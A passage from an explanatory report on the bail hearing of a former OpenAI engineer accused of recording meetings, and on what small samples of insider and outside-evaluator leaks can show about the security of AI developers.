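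A week later, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to pay half, and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

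The two sides disagree about what investigators have found since the arrest. Prosecutors say Alfozan's personal computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of them including discussions of possible trade secrets. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Both statements could be true, because a recording may contain a secret without proving why someone made it. OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data.

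If the prosecutors are right about the recordings, someone was recording at OpenAI for weeks before staff found the device, and most of the month's conversations might already have leaked by then. The risk of losing a salary and career would also have failed to deter an employee. If Alfozan is acquitted, the case won't be evidence for either point, though it will still show that a person can lose their job and spend several weeks in jail because of an accusation alone.

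Whoever planted the recorder, one practical lesson of the case for developers is that permission to enter a building shouldn't include permission to enter every room. An escorted evaluator would have had fewer chances to visit an executive conference room alone than someone whose badge and face were familiar. The complaint doesn't accuse any outside researcher.

### Why a short list of outsider leaks proves little

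Employees were responsible for several of the serious known cases, while the table lists no outside safety evaluator who stole weights or training methods. This is weak evidence that evaluators are trustworthy, because very few of them have had the chance to steal anything important. Evaluators have had deep access only since 2026, in small teams and often for weeks at a time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 5,000 employees and one of them steals something each year. If its 50 embedded evaluators were each as likely to steal as an employee, the developer should expect one theft by an evaluator every 100 years. If they were ten times as likely, it should expect one every ten years, and would still have about a 90% chance of no evaluator theft in any single year. A year without one therefore can't show whether evaluators are as safe as employees or ten times as likely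 to steal.

Small numbers could mislead in the other direction too. A single theft by one of those 50 evaluators would make the group's theft rate for that year 100 times that of employees. Developers would be tempted to end embedded access, though the theft might have been extremely bad luck. They would need to look at how it happened and whether an employee could have done the same.

Better records would help show whether these measures deter leaks, at least for accidents and minor breaches, which are common enough to compare statistically. Developers could confidentially give an independent body the number of employees and outsiders at each level of access, how long they had it, and every confirmed or suspected leak. The body could publish totals without naming anyone. It would also need to record how closely each group was monitored, because evaluators on logged machines may appear to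 break more rules only because more of their violations are detected.
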